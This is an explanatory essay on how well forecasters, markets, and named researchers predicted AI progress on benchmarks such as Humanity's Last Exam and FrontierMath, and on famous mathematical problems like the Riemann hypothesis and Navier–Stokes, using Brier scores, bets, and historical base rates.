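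Scale AI's results gave much less reason for optimism. The best score on the official leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain with the company was 25.32% on 7 August. A straight line from o1's 9.1% at the exam's launch through that score reaches about 37% at the end of December, and one from the April record through the August record reaches about 33%. Either would have been much closer to the dashboard's 38.3% than the traders' forecast was. Straight lines don't always forecast scores well, and these may have come close by luck. But to reach 50%, the official record would have had to rise by almost 25 points in under five months, after rising by 16 in the previous six and a half.

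By 6 December, traders in Manifold's first market had lowered their estimate of the chance of a score above 50% to 11%. Five days later, OpenAI reported a score of exactly 50.0%.

### Which score counts

OpenAI's figure was for GPT-5.2 Pro with tools on the full exam. On 29 December Zoom announced 53.0% for its own system. Both companies measured their own products. Zoom's list also includes a separate ranking for the 2,158 questions without pictures, on which its system scored 55.2%. The Metaculus forecasts look very different depending on which of these scores they are compared with.

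| Best score around the end of 2025 | Score | Error of the 64.6% median | Error of the 55.4% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's dashboard, 2 February 2026 | 38.3% | 26.3 points too high | 17.1 points too high |
| Full exam with tools, GPT-5.2 Pro, reported by OpenAI | 50.0% | 14.6 points too high | 5.4 points too high |
| Full exam with tools, Zoom's system, reported by Zoom | 53.0% | 11.6 points too high | 2.4 points too high |
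| Text-only questions with tools, Zoom's system, reported by Zoom | 55.2% | 9.4 points too high | 0.2 points too high |

Both medians are too high in every row, but the size of the error matters, since a forecast that misses by 2.4 points is good and one that misses by 17 is a serious failure. The last row should not count because Metaculus asked about the full exam. Choosing among the other rows is harder. The dashboard has the advantage of being run by people who do not sell the models, but someone who asks for the best score "by an AI" could reasonably mean the best system available, including its tools.

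The choice of source could decide whether Manifold's traders were right. Under the first market's rules, Scale AI's leaderboard points to "no" for a score above 50%, while Zoom's announcement would support "yes" if it counts as a credible source. OpenAI's 50.0% would not be enough on its own, because it is not above 50%. In the second market, a score on a boundary belongs to the higher band, so 50.0% would count as 50% to 60%.

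The December price of 11% gives an almost perfect Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is no, and a very bad 0.79 if it is yes. The May price of 55% gives 0.30 if the answer is no and 0.20 if it is yes. Traders who had closely followed the official results all year could therefore end up with a far worse score than those who had guessed optimistically in May, because of one press release two days before the deadline.

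Chance variation matters only for scores near 50%. On 2,500 questions, a system that scores 50% has a margin of error of about two points in either direction, so GPT-5.2 Pro's true rate could have been above or below half. The dashboard's 38.3% is about twelve standard errors below 50%, too large a gap for luck with the questions to explain.

The organisers also changed the exam during the forecasting period. The January 2025 paper describes 3,000 questions. In April, Phan and colleagues settled on 2,500 after removing errors that the public had reported and questions that were too easy to search for. To find these searchable questions, they picked out those that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, and people then checked each one. They also replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini as the model that compares answers with the official ones, and noted that different judges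 can disagree on borderline cases. Models scored about the same on both versions of the exam, so these changes do not explain why the forecasts were too high, but forecasts made in January and May were for slightly different exams.

### Grok 4's many scores

The launch of Grok 4 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 9 July 2025 best illustrates how much the choice of score matters. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the model scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution. Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several AI agents work on the same problem, scored 44.4%. Zoom lists Grok 4 Heavy's score on the text-only questions as 50.7%.

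Less than six months after the exam's release, xAI had two scores on the same day: about 25% on the full exam and above 50% on the text-only questions. The first was close to the best result on the official leaderboard a month later. The second covered only a subset, which xAI charted separately, so it did not fulfill the 50% forecast by Phan and colleagues. But a reader who saw only that score, with almost six months of the forecast period left, could easily have concluded that the forecast was already safe.

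Leaving out the picture questions helped Grok 4 Heavy far more than it helped later systems. Its score of 44.4% on the full exam is about 1,110 correct answers, and its 50.7% on the text-only questions is about 1,094. If both scores come from the same run, Grok 4 Heavy answered only about 16 of the 342 picture questions correctly, or 5%. The same calculation gives 39% of the picture questions for Zoom's system and 40% for Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both systems scored only about two points higher on the text-only questions than on the full exam.

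Another difficulty with tools is that a system with web search might find an answer it could not have worked out. The questions are public, and copies of them have spread across the web, along with papers and blog posts that discuss the answers. Zoom therefore marks the systems whose developers mention filtering out such pages, and warns that even these filters may be incomplete, for example if they block only one website. GPT-5.2 Pro and Zoom's own system have the mark. Grok 4 Heavy does not, though xAI may have used a filter without Zoom finding any mention of it.

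There is still a good case for counting scores achieved with tools, because people who use these systems for work usually let them search and calculate, and a forecast about what AI can do is of little use if it ignores that. But few forecasters in early 2025 specified whether they meant scores with or without tools. Phan and colleagues wrote about "models", which they had tested without tools, so the most natural reading is that they were forecasting the score without tools, which stood at 38.3% a year later.

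### How late the 50% forecast was

The error can also be measured as a delay, which gives a different impression from the error in points. If Zoom's own system counts, the top score on the full exam with tools passed 50% two days before the end of 2025. Without it, the first entry above 50% in Zoom's list is Kimi K2.5, which scored 50.2% on 27 January 2026, about four weeks later than forecast. Several other companies passed 50% in February.

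The delay was longer when measured by independent tests instead of the developers' own figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model one attempt at each of the text-only questions. By late August 2026, the top score on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The record on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard had been 38.3% at the beginning of February. The two organisations do not measure exactly the same thing, but their results suggest that single models passed 50% between one and eight months after the end of 2025.

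This is a modest delay for a forecast that missed by so many points. Even the higher Metaculus median, 64.6%, was reached only a little over three months late on the most generous measure for the full exam, when Anthropic reported 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview with tools on 7 April 2026. The reported record had risen by almost 12 points in 14 weeks, and at that rate a forecast can be wrong by more than ten points but only about three months off on the date.

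The rise in scores then slowed. Zoom's 23 July list still had Claude Mythos Preview in first place, with a score just above the 64.5% that Anthropic reported in June for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A forecast that extended the spring's rise through the summer would again have been too optimistic.

For 2026, the first users to answer Good Judgment Open's question expected scores on the dashboard to catch up. They gave a 34% chance to a best score from 50% to just under 55%, 45% to one from 55% to just under 65%, and 21% to one from 65% to just under 75%, which implies a median of about 59% on 18 December 2026. They gave no chance to a score below 50%, although the record at the time was almost 12 points below that. This looks rash after the failed forecasts of 2025, though later results from Artificial Analysis suggest they were right to expect higher scores. They also ruled out a score of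 75% or more, so they expected the exam to remain unsaturated for another year.

### The 85% question on FrontierMath

Metaculus also asked about a much higher threshold on a mathematics benchmark, in *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The question drew 293 forecasters, far more than the HLE question, and the answer was no. The best score Epoch AI had measured by the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

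This question's resolution alone does not show that anyone was optimistic. Whoever wrote the question chose the 85% threshold, and a user could forecast correctly by calling that score very unlikely. The AI Digest survey had a median forecast of 40% for the same benchmark and deadline, which suggests that most people who followed the subject expected a score well below 85%.

Some users' comments gave good reasons to doubt that an AI system would reach 85%. One user thought that about 10% of the problems were probably faulty. If so, a perfect mathematician would score only about 90%, and an AI system would need to solve roughly 94% of the sound problems to reach 85%. Another pointed out that the rules did not allow tools. On the other side, someone cited a recent result of 49%, which was higher than anything Epoch AI measured that year but still 36 points below 85%.

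In 2025 traders on Manifold also debated whether HLE or FrontierMath was harder, and one wrote that he did not think HLE was. By June 2026 the record on FrontierMath's Tier 4 had passed 80%, but in July the best reported score on HLE, also largely a mathematics test, was still below 65%. Errors in HLE's answer key may explain part of the difference. Forecasters who expected scores on the two benchmarks to rise together would have been too optimistic about HLE or too cautious about FrontierMath.

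### An older exam target: the Todai Robot

In 2011, long before either benchmark existed, the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo started the Todai Robot project under the mathematician Noriko Arai. ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo.) The team wanted its system to get a high score on the national university entrance test by 2016 and to pass the University of Tokyo's own, much harder entrance exam by 2021.

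In a 2016 mock version of the national test, the system scored 525 out of 950 points. That was better than the average candidate but far from enough for the University of Tokyo. That November, the team gave up on the 2021 goal because its methods could not handle questions that required understanding a text.

The original target was a ten-year research goal, not a probability, so it is poor evidence about one-year forecasts. Still, it was too optimistic about what the team could build. The decision to stop came just before language models began to improve rapidly. General-purpose models not designed for Japanese entrance exams have since scored far higher on the successor to the national test than the Todai Robot did.

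## Predictions and wagers by named people

Half a century before the Todai Robot project set its ten-year research goal, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They made the prediction in a lecture that the journal *Operations Research* published in 1958. They also expected a computer to become world chess champion in that time.

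Neither of the events Simon and Newell predicted had happened by 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. A good candidate for the theorem came only in 1996, when William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about the axioms of Boolean algebra. Mathematicians can disagree about whether that result is "important", which Simon and Newell did not define. Either way, the prediction was too optimistic by decades.

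Simon and Newell had some evidence for their prediction, since their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. But those were known theorems of elementary logic, and proving them is different from finding a new theorem that mathematicians care about. Simon and Newell also had a reason to be bold, because they were trying to win attention for a field that barely existed.

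Few well-known predictions of this kind concern a single year.

### Claims about the next year or two

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk said that the model might discover new physics in the following year and almost certainly would within two years. The first prediction cannot be proved wrong, because he said only that it might happen. The second has a deadline of July 2027, so nobody can score it yet. Musk also did not explain what would count as new physics, which could mean anything from a new particle to a formula that fits old data slightly better. He was presenting his own company's product, and bold claims attract attention at a launch, but few people check them two years later. His statement is therefore poor evidence of what well-informed people expected.

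Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors took a greater risk of being proved wrong by including many figures in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario of how AI might overtake humans by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they compared the figures for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development the scenario places twelve months ahead would take just over eighteen.

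Their clearest miss on a benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a software test on which AI Digest's respondents also overestimated scores. Looking only a few months ahead, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Other figures were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value in October.

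The 65% is a rough figure. The average pace over the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's group averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a central run of the group's forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the graph the group first published, which contained an error. People who grade their own predictions have a motive to choose the higher average, so the group's preference for the lower one makes its verdict of "too optimistic" more credible. That verdict covers software, money and computing power, but not mathematics or exams.

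The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024. She later reported that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3's announced score exceeded her forecast about a week after she registered it. Like most of the survey's respondents, she was much too cautious about the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which she expected to reach about $17 billion.

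Cotra called this pattern the reverse of what she described as the conventional wisdom, that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI is in practice. Her own benchmark forecasts tended to be too optimistic, except in mathematics.

### Mathematicians who expected more time

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, it asked several prominent mathematicians about the problems. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers of Cambridge thought that solving even one was well beyond current systems. The best systems already scored about 2%, so Gowers was probably commenting on problems harder than average.

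Tao's forecast that FrontierMath would resist AI for "several years" was too cautious, though how far off it was depends on what "resist" means. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved a quarter of the benchmark. Solving most of it took longer, and the record was still 40.7% at the end of 2025. But the record on the later and harder Tier 4 had passed 80% by June 2026, about nineteen months after his remark, so the forecast was too cautious even by this more generous standard.

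Tao made a more famous remark in October 2026, five weeks before Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. People have repeated the remark in several versions:

- In Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, two Wall Street Journal reporters wrote that Tao thought humans and AI might be able to conquer the problem by 2050.
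- The columnist Pratik Kanjilal, in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, wrote that Tao thought a solution could not be expected before 2050.
- A list of failed predictions, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, has Tao saying that the problem needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050".

"Maybe 2050" could be a median, a guess at the earliest plausible date, or a way of saying "not soon". Ruling out a proof before 2050 was a firm prediction that failed within weeks, but saying that a proof might come by 2050 leaves open that it could come the next year, or not by 2050 at all.

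If Tao meant 2050 as his median and thought the proof equally likely to come in any year until someone found it, a 50% chance over 24 years implies just under 3% for the coming year and about 0.3% for the next five weeks. On that reading, he would have been far too cautious. But his remark contains no such number, and a constant chance is a poor assumption when AI systems are improving quickly.

Tao's other statements from 2026 make it hard to describe him as an AI doubter. Nicholson (2026) reports in *Terence Tao* that in September 2024 Tao compared an OpenAI model to a mediocre graduate student, but by March 2026 he considered AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. In *Math 2.0*, his lecture slides from October, Tao (2026) wrote that AI could now solve many open problems once thought difficult in relatively little time, but that most problems at the frontier remained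 unsolved even with massive computation.

Tao had also given a reason to expect Riemann to take longer than other problems. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He may have been right about what a proof would require but wrong about how soon an AI system could help to supply it, since Alpöge wrote that he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas when Claude began to outpace him. A chapter of the same interview (Patel, *Terence Tao*) is headed "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". The Riemann proof fits that prediction, because a human expert steered the model.

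Other mathematicians described their expectations only after the event. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never thought he would see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis settled in his lifetime. OpenAI announced it had proved that statement, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, in October. Alpöge had assumed he had decades to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Neither man had an obvious reason to exaggerate his surprise, but these are recollections, not dated forecasts.

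Some doubts that look like failed forecasts were about a narrower question. The Navier–Stokes problem is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In the spring of 2026, Vlad Vicol of New York University said of one approach to it, "It doesn't look promising." Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* describes that approach. A team working with Google DeepMind was looking for flows of a frictionless fluid that become infinitely fast while spinning around a central axis. Vicol and two colleagues had shown that almost none of these flows would survive once friction was added. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but a solution by another method would not contradict him.

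### Litt's wager on research papers

Bets are easier to interpret because both sides must agree on terms and the odds reveal something about their beliefs. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, posted a thread on X mocking what he saw as inflated claims about AI. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped create FrontierMath, replied by proposing a bet.

Besiroglu bet $250 against Litt's $750 that, by 2030, AI models could autonomously produce number theory papers that Litt judged as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. Litt described the terms in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. He had written that AI would quite likely contribute to such a paper by then, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

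At these odds, the bet is fair if the event has a 25% chance, because Besiroglu would then lose $250 three times for every time he won $750. Litt therefore presumably put the chance below 25% and Besiroglu above it. Besiroglu could sensibly have taken the bet even if he gave AI only a 30% chance of succeeding.

Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than eighteen months into a bet meant to last almost five years. OpenAI had just announced that its model Astra had solved several long-standing problems. The bet was technically still open, and Litt acknowledged that "it still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon." His concession is therefore a revised forecast, and he was also the bet's judge. It is still good evidence that his original forecast was too cautious, since he gave up $750 when he could have waited more than three years.

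He attributed his error to having expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. Instead, models became very good at a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also noticed in 2025 that models knew far more than any person but still did not do good research, so he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because the models' enormous knowledge could make up for them.

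Cotra's prediction had a much shorter horizon than Litt's bet. She was about 80% confident that AI would not produce a paper fit for a top mathematics journal from scratch in 2026. A paper in theoretical computer science or for a leading conference would also have counted. Her standard is lower than Litt's, because many more papers meet it. Her forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64 if AI could do this in 2026, and 0.04 if it could not.

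### What the odds reveal

Litt also lost a bet on the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3, he and Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds on whether a proof would exist by the end of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The proof came six weeks before the deadline.

Litt lost to Schwartz, but his bet was reasonable when he made it. At even odds, he only needed to think a proof was less likely than not, and almost everyone thought so. Even in November 2026, the central estimate on Metaculus for the year of a proof was 2035. If the true chance in December 2024 was 5%, Litt's expected profit was $180, and Schwartz's expected loss was the same amount.

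Mowshowitz remarks that the bet should have been very easy to hedge. Suppose Litt could have bought contracts elsewhere for 5 cents each that paid $1 if a proof appeared in time. If he had bought 400 of them for $20, he would have made $180 whether or not a proof appeared in time. Without a proof, he would have won $200 from Schwartz and lost the $20. With one, he would have lost $200 to Schwartz and collected $400 from the contracts, which had cost him $20.

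The result is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the bet was on a proof by anyone. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a draft proof of more than 900 pages that other mathematicians are still checking. If he had finished it and others had confirmed it before the end of 2026, Schwartz would have won without any contribution from AI.

A bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, shows that someone can win a bet that an event will happen while expecting that it won't. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, and looked for a prediction on which their views differed. In February 2022, Christiano recorded that he gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

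AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. But if his probability was close to the 16% he named, he had also thought gold unlikely, and both forecasts were cautious. If 8% and 16% were their actual probabilities, the Brier scores are about 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. They could not have made an even-money bet, because both would have wanted to bet against gold. At seven-to-one odds, with Christiano paying $700 if AI won gold and receiving $100 if it did not, each would have expected to profit.

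An AI winning gold was also stronger evidence about the two forecasters than no AI winning it would have been. Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, which counts substantially in his favour. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have been ahead by only 92% to 84%, a ratio of about 1.1, which should hardly have changed a reader's opinion of either of them. Christiano did better on whether AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem. He had given that a 4% chance, and all the models that won gold in 2025 failed on problem 6. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would solve the hardest problem in 2026.

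| Who, and when | Claim | Horizon | Stated or implied odds | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 10 years | None | Not by 1968 | Optimistic |
| Christiano, Feb 2022 | AI gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | About 3½ years | Below 8% | Yes | Cautious |
| Yudkowsky, Feb 2022 | The same | About 3½ years | Above 16% | Yes | Cautious, if below 50% |
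| Tao, Nov 2024 | FrontierMath will resist AI | "Several years at least" | None | Tier 4 record above 80% by June 2026 | Cautious |
| Cotra, Dec 2024 | Benchmark scores at the end of 2025 | About 1 year | Numerical forecasts | Lower than forecast on nearly all, but not on FrontierMath | Mostly optimistic |
| Litt, Dec 2024 | No proof of Riemann by the end of 2026 | 2 years | Proof below 50% | Proof in Nov 2026 | Cautious |
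| Litt, March 2025 | No autonomous AI papers at *Annals* level by 2030 | Almost 5 years | Papers below 25% | Conceded in Aug 2026 | Cautious |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | A few months | None | 74.5% | Optimistic |
| Musk, July 2025 | Grok will almost certainly discover new physics | 2 years | "Almost certainly" | Still open | None yet |
| Tao, Oct 2026 | Riemann may take until about 2050 | About 24 years | None | Proof in Nov 2026 | Cautious, if a median |

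The two settled forecasts covering about a year or less were both mainly too optimistic, and both were mostly about tasks other than mathematics. Since 2020, nearly all the wrong forecasts and bets about mathematics have been too cautious, but they covered longer periods. The table therefore cannot show whether the subject or the length of the forecast explains the difference.

### How people choose which predictions to remember

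On 20 July 2026 an X user called Myk posted a joke in the form of an imaginary diary, in which the Riemann hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026. Alpöge announced the real proof on 20 November, and independent mathematicians confirmed the computer check a day later, so Mowshowitz credits Myk with exact timing. The date was a lucky guess, and anyone who searches social media after a surprising event can find someone who seems to have predicted it. In the same diary, Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February and someone dismisses the halting problem as a confusion. Gödel and Alan Turing proved those results in the 1930s, and no AI system will overturn them.

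Litt made a similar joke in March 2025 about someone who thinks AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but Apple won't deliver a Siri based on a language model until 2027. It now reads like a surprisingly accurate forecast, though he had a bet against a proof by that date.

People who collect failed predictions may be tempted to choose ones that discredit one side. The list that Mowshowitz quotes contains predictions that AI would stall or miss a milestone, so it can only make sceptics look bad. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Simon and Newell's optimistic predictions to attack the claims of AI researchers.

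Some well-known statements about the Riemann hypothesis are not forecasts. The day after Litt's bet with Schwartz, Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine that AI had just proved the hypothesis, because they would predictably hear that news at some point. He gave no date, so no deadline could have proved him wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, names Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, among the people surprised by the proof. In September 2024 Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the problem. He was complaining about hype and gave no date or probability. Also in 2024, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". He was describing what such an AI would mean for the world, and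 did not say when to expect one.

Häggström had planned to include another early warning, a 2019 blog post by the writer Scott Alexander. He remembered the post as being about the Riemann hypothesis, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander's example was a different Millennium problem, P versus NP.

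## Famous open problems: the odds given and what happened in 2026

### How long conjectures stay open

A forecaster who distrusts remembered predictions can instead look at how often mathematicians settle a famous problem in an ordinary year. Hisano and Sornette (2012) tried to estimate this rate in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, after a debate in *New Scientist* about whether past waiting times could predict future proofs. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled in any given year, for an average wait of about 100 years.

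Under this model, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years is as likely to be solved in the next year as one posed last week. Each has a probability of e^(−0.01t) of staying open for another t years. Six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open at the start of 2026, so the chance that all six would stay open through the year was e^(−0.06), or 94.2%, and the chance that at least one would be solved was about 5.8%.

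AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a slightly lower rate. Its researchers listed the conjectures they found on Wikipedia in 2014, updated the list in 2020, and estimated a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of all notable conjectures are still open after a century. The average wait is longer, at 144 years, because a half-life of 100 years corresponds to a yearly rate of ln 2/100, or 0.7%. At that rate, there is a 4% chance that at least one of six problems is resolved within a year.

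Both figures are uncertain. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data for a meaningful answer, and that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution. AI Impacts warns that its list is biased because it includes only conjectures that people remember as notable. A conjecture proved within two years may never become famous, so such a list probably overrepresents long waits for a proof.

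The record of the Millennium problems fits these rates. Between 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute published its list, and the end of 2025, mathematicians solved one problem, the Poincaré conjecture. Adding together the years each problem was open gives roughly 155 years, so the rate was about 0.6% per problem per year, though one solution is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

Dan Mayland counted differently in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noted that the seven problems were about a hundred years old on average and that only one had been solved. That would be one solution in a combined 700 years, or less than a 1% chance per year that any of the remaining six is solved. But the years before 2000 should not count, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose only problems that were still open then.

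### What forecasters expected

In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked for the chance that this would happen before July 2025. In about November 2024, 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1%. No AI system solved one in time, so the forecast has an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

The 1% forecast was also consistent with history. At the historical rate of 1% per problem per year, the chance that anyone would solve one of the six problems in the remaining seven or eight months was just under 4%. Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next one, which puts the chance of AI solving one in that time at about 1.5%. The forecast's good score proves little, though, because a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025, which is also excellent.

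Forecasts from November 2025 are a better test, because they were made almost exactly a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one. On related Metaculus questions, the median date for the next solution to any of the problems was September 2031, with a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028. The median was December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP, though only 21 people had forecast the individual problems.

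A median of December 2059 implies a 2% chance for the year after the forecast, if the chance is the same every year. That was two or three times the historical rate, so these forecasters had made some allowance for AI, but far too little.

The median forecast for the Riemann hypothesis then moved from the 2040s in July 2026 to 2035 just before the proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi. He adds that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so current opinion probably favored a date somewhat earlier than 2035. Taken at face value, a median of 2035 implies a chance of about 8% a year, and just under 1% for the rest of 2026.

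An AI model did no better. Peter Wildeford posted an answer in which Claude gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". That would include the Metaculus median, which implied about 0.9%. Human mathematicians' historical rate of 1% a year gives 0.11% for 40 days, so Claude's figure was lower than if AI had contributed nothing. Claude later said its biggest error was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

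The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Mayland gave about twice that for 2030, at 40%, along with 2% for 2027 and 80% for 2040.

The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In early 2025 he said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, and press coverage later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. No company had announced a solution by mid-2026, but OpenAI announced one to Navier–Stokes in September, so the remark was only about two months too optimistic as a forecast of what AI could do. It was far more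 accurate than the panel's medians suggested, although Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying it.

Later, the institute's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. If "additional" means besides Navier–Stokes, they were forecasting less than four months ahead. At the historical rate, the chance that any of the other five problems would be solved in that time is about 1.5%. Even for all six problems over a full year, it is only 5.8%. So these superforecasters also expected AI to speed up progress, but they were still too cautious if the Riemann proof counts.

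### What happened

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, as when two equilateral triangles with unit sides share a side. The conjecture concerns how fast the maximum grows when n is large. Understanding AI called this the first time a language model had resolved a "somewhat famous problem". The problem is not on the Clay Institute's list, so the result settled none of the forecasts above. It came six months before the Riemann proof. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, the Metaculus median for Riemann was still in the 2040s.

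**Navier–Stokes.** On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which means that a smooth flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the company's mathematicians directed the agents, which ran on an unreleased model, and had also checked the result in Lean.

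The result is about a fluid under a smooth external force. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown.

A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about related work with Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic but did this research in a personal capacity. Their work built on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Their papers showed that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force.

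Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of his employer, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). Disputes like this also make forecasts harder to score. If a question requires an AI system to work on its own, the answer may depend on how much the people directing it already knew about a promising route, and outsiders can't easily establish that.

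On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper with a stronger claim. They argue that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Hindustan Times reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** The Riemann zeta function is zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other points have real part 1/2, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. In August 2026 staff at Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove it. Anthropic reports that Claude failed but produced a smaller new result in the attempt, which two of the company's mathematicians examined. A forecaster could easily have taken the failure as a reason to expect a long wait.

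Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the proof may already have existed for several days when the Metaculus forecast, just before the announcement, was still 2035.

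If each of six independent problems has a 1% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance that two or more are solved in the same year is about one in 700. If both results stand, AI had clearly raised the rate. The two results were not independent, though, since one advance in AI can bring several problems within reach at once. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

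### From announcement to acceptance

When newspapers reported that AI had "solved" these problems, "solved" could mean that someone had announced a proof, a computer had checked it, mathematicians understood it, or the profession had accepted it. Until recently, most mathematicians accepted a proof only after someone had read and understood it. Formal verification has separated these steps, because a computer can check a proof before anyone understands it.

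The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. A computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones, but a person still has to check that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Human mathematicians had written that statement well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that included the statement and added the theory behind it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to make it easier to prove.

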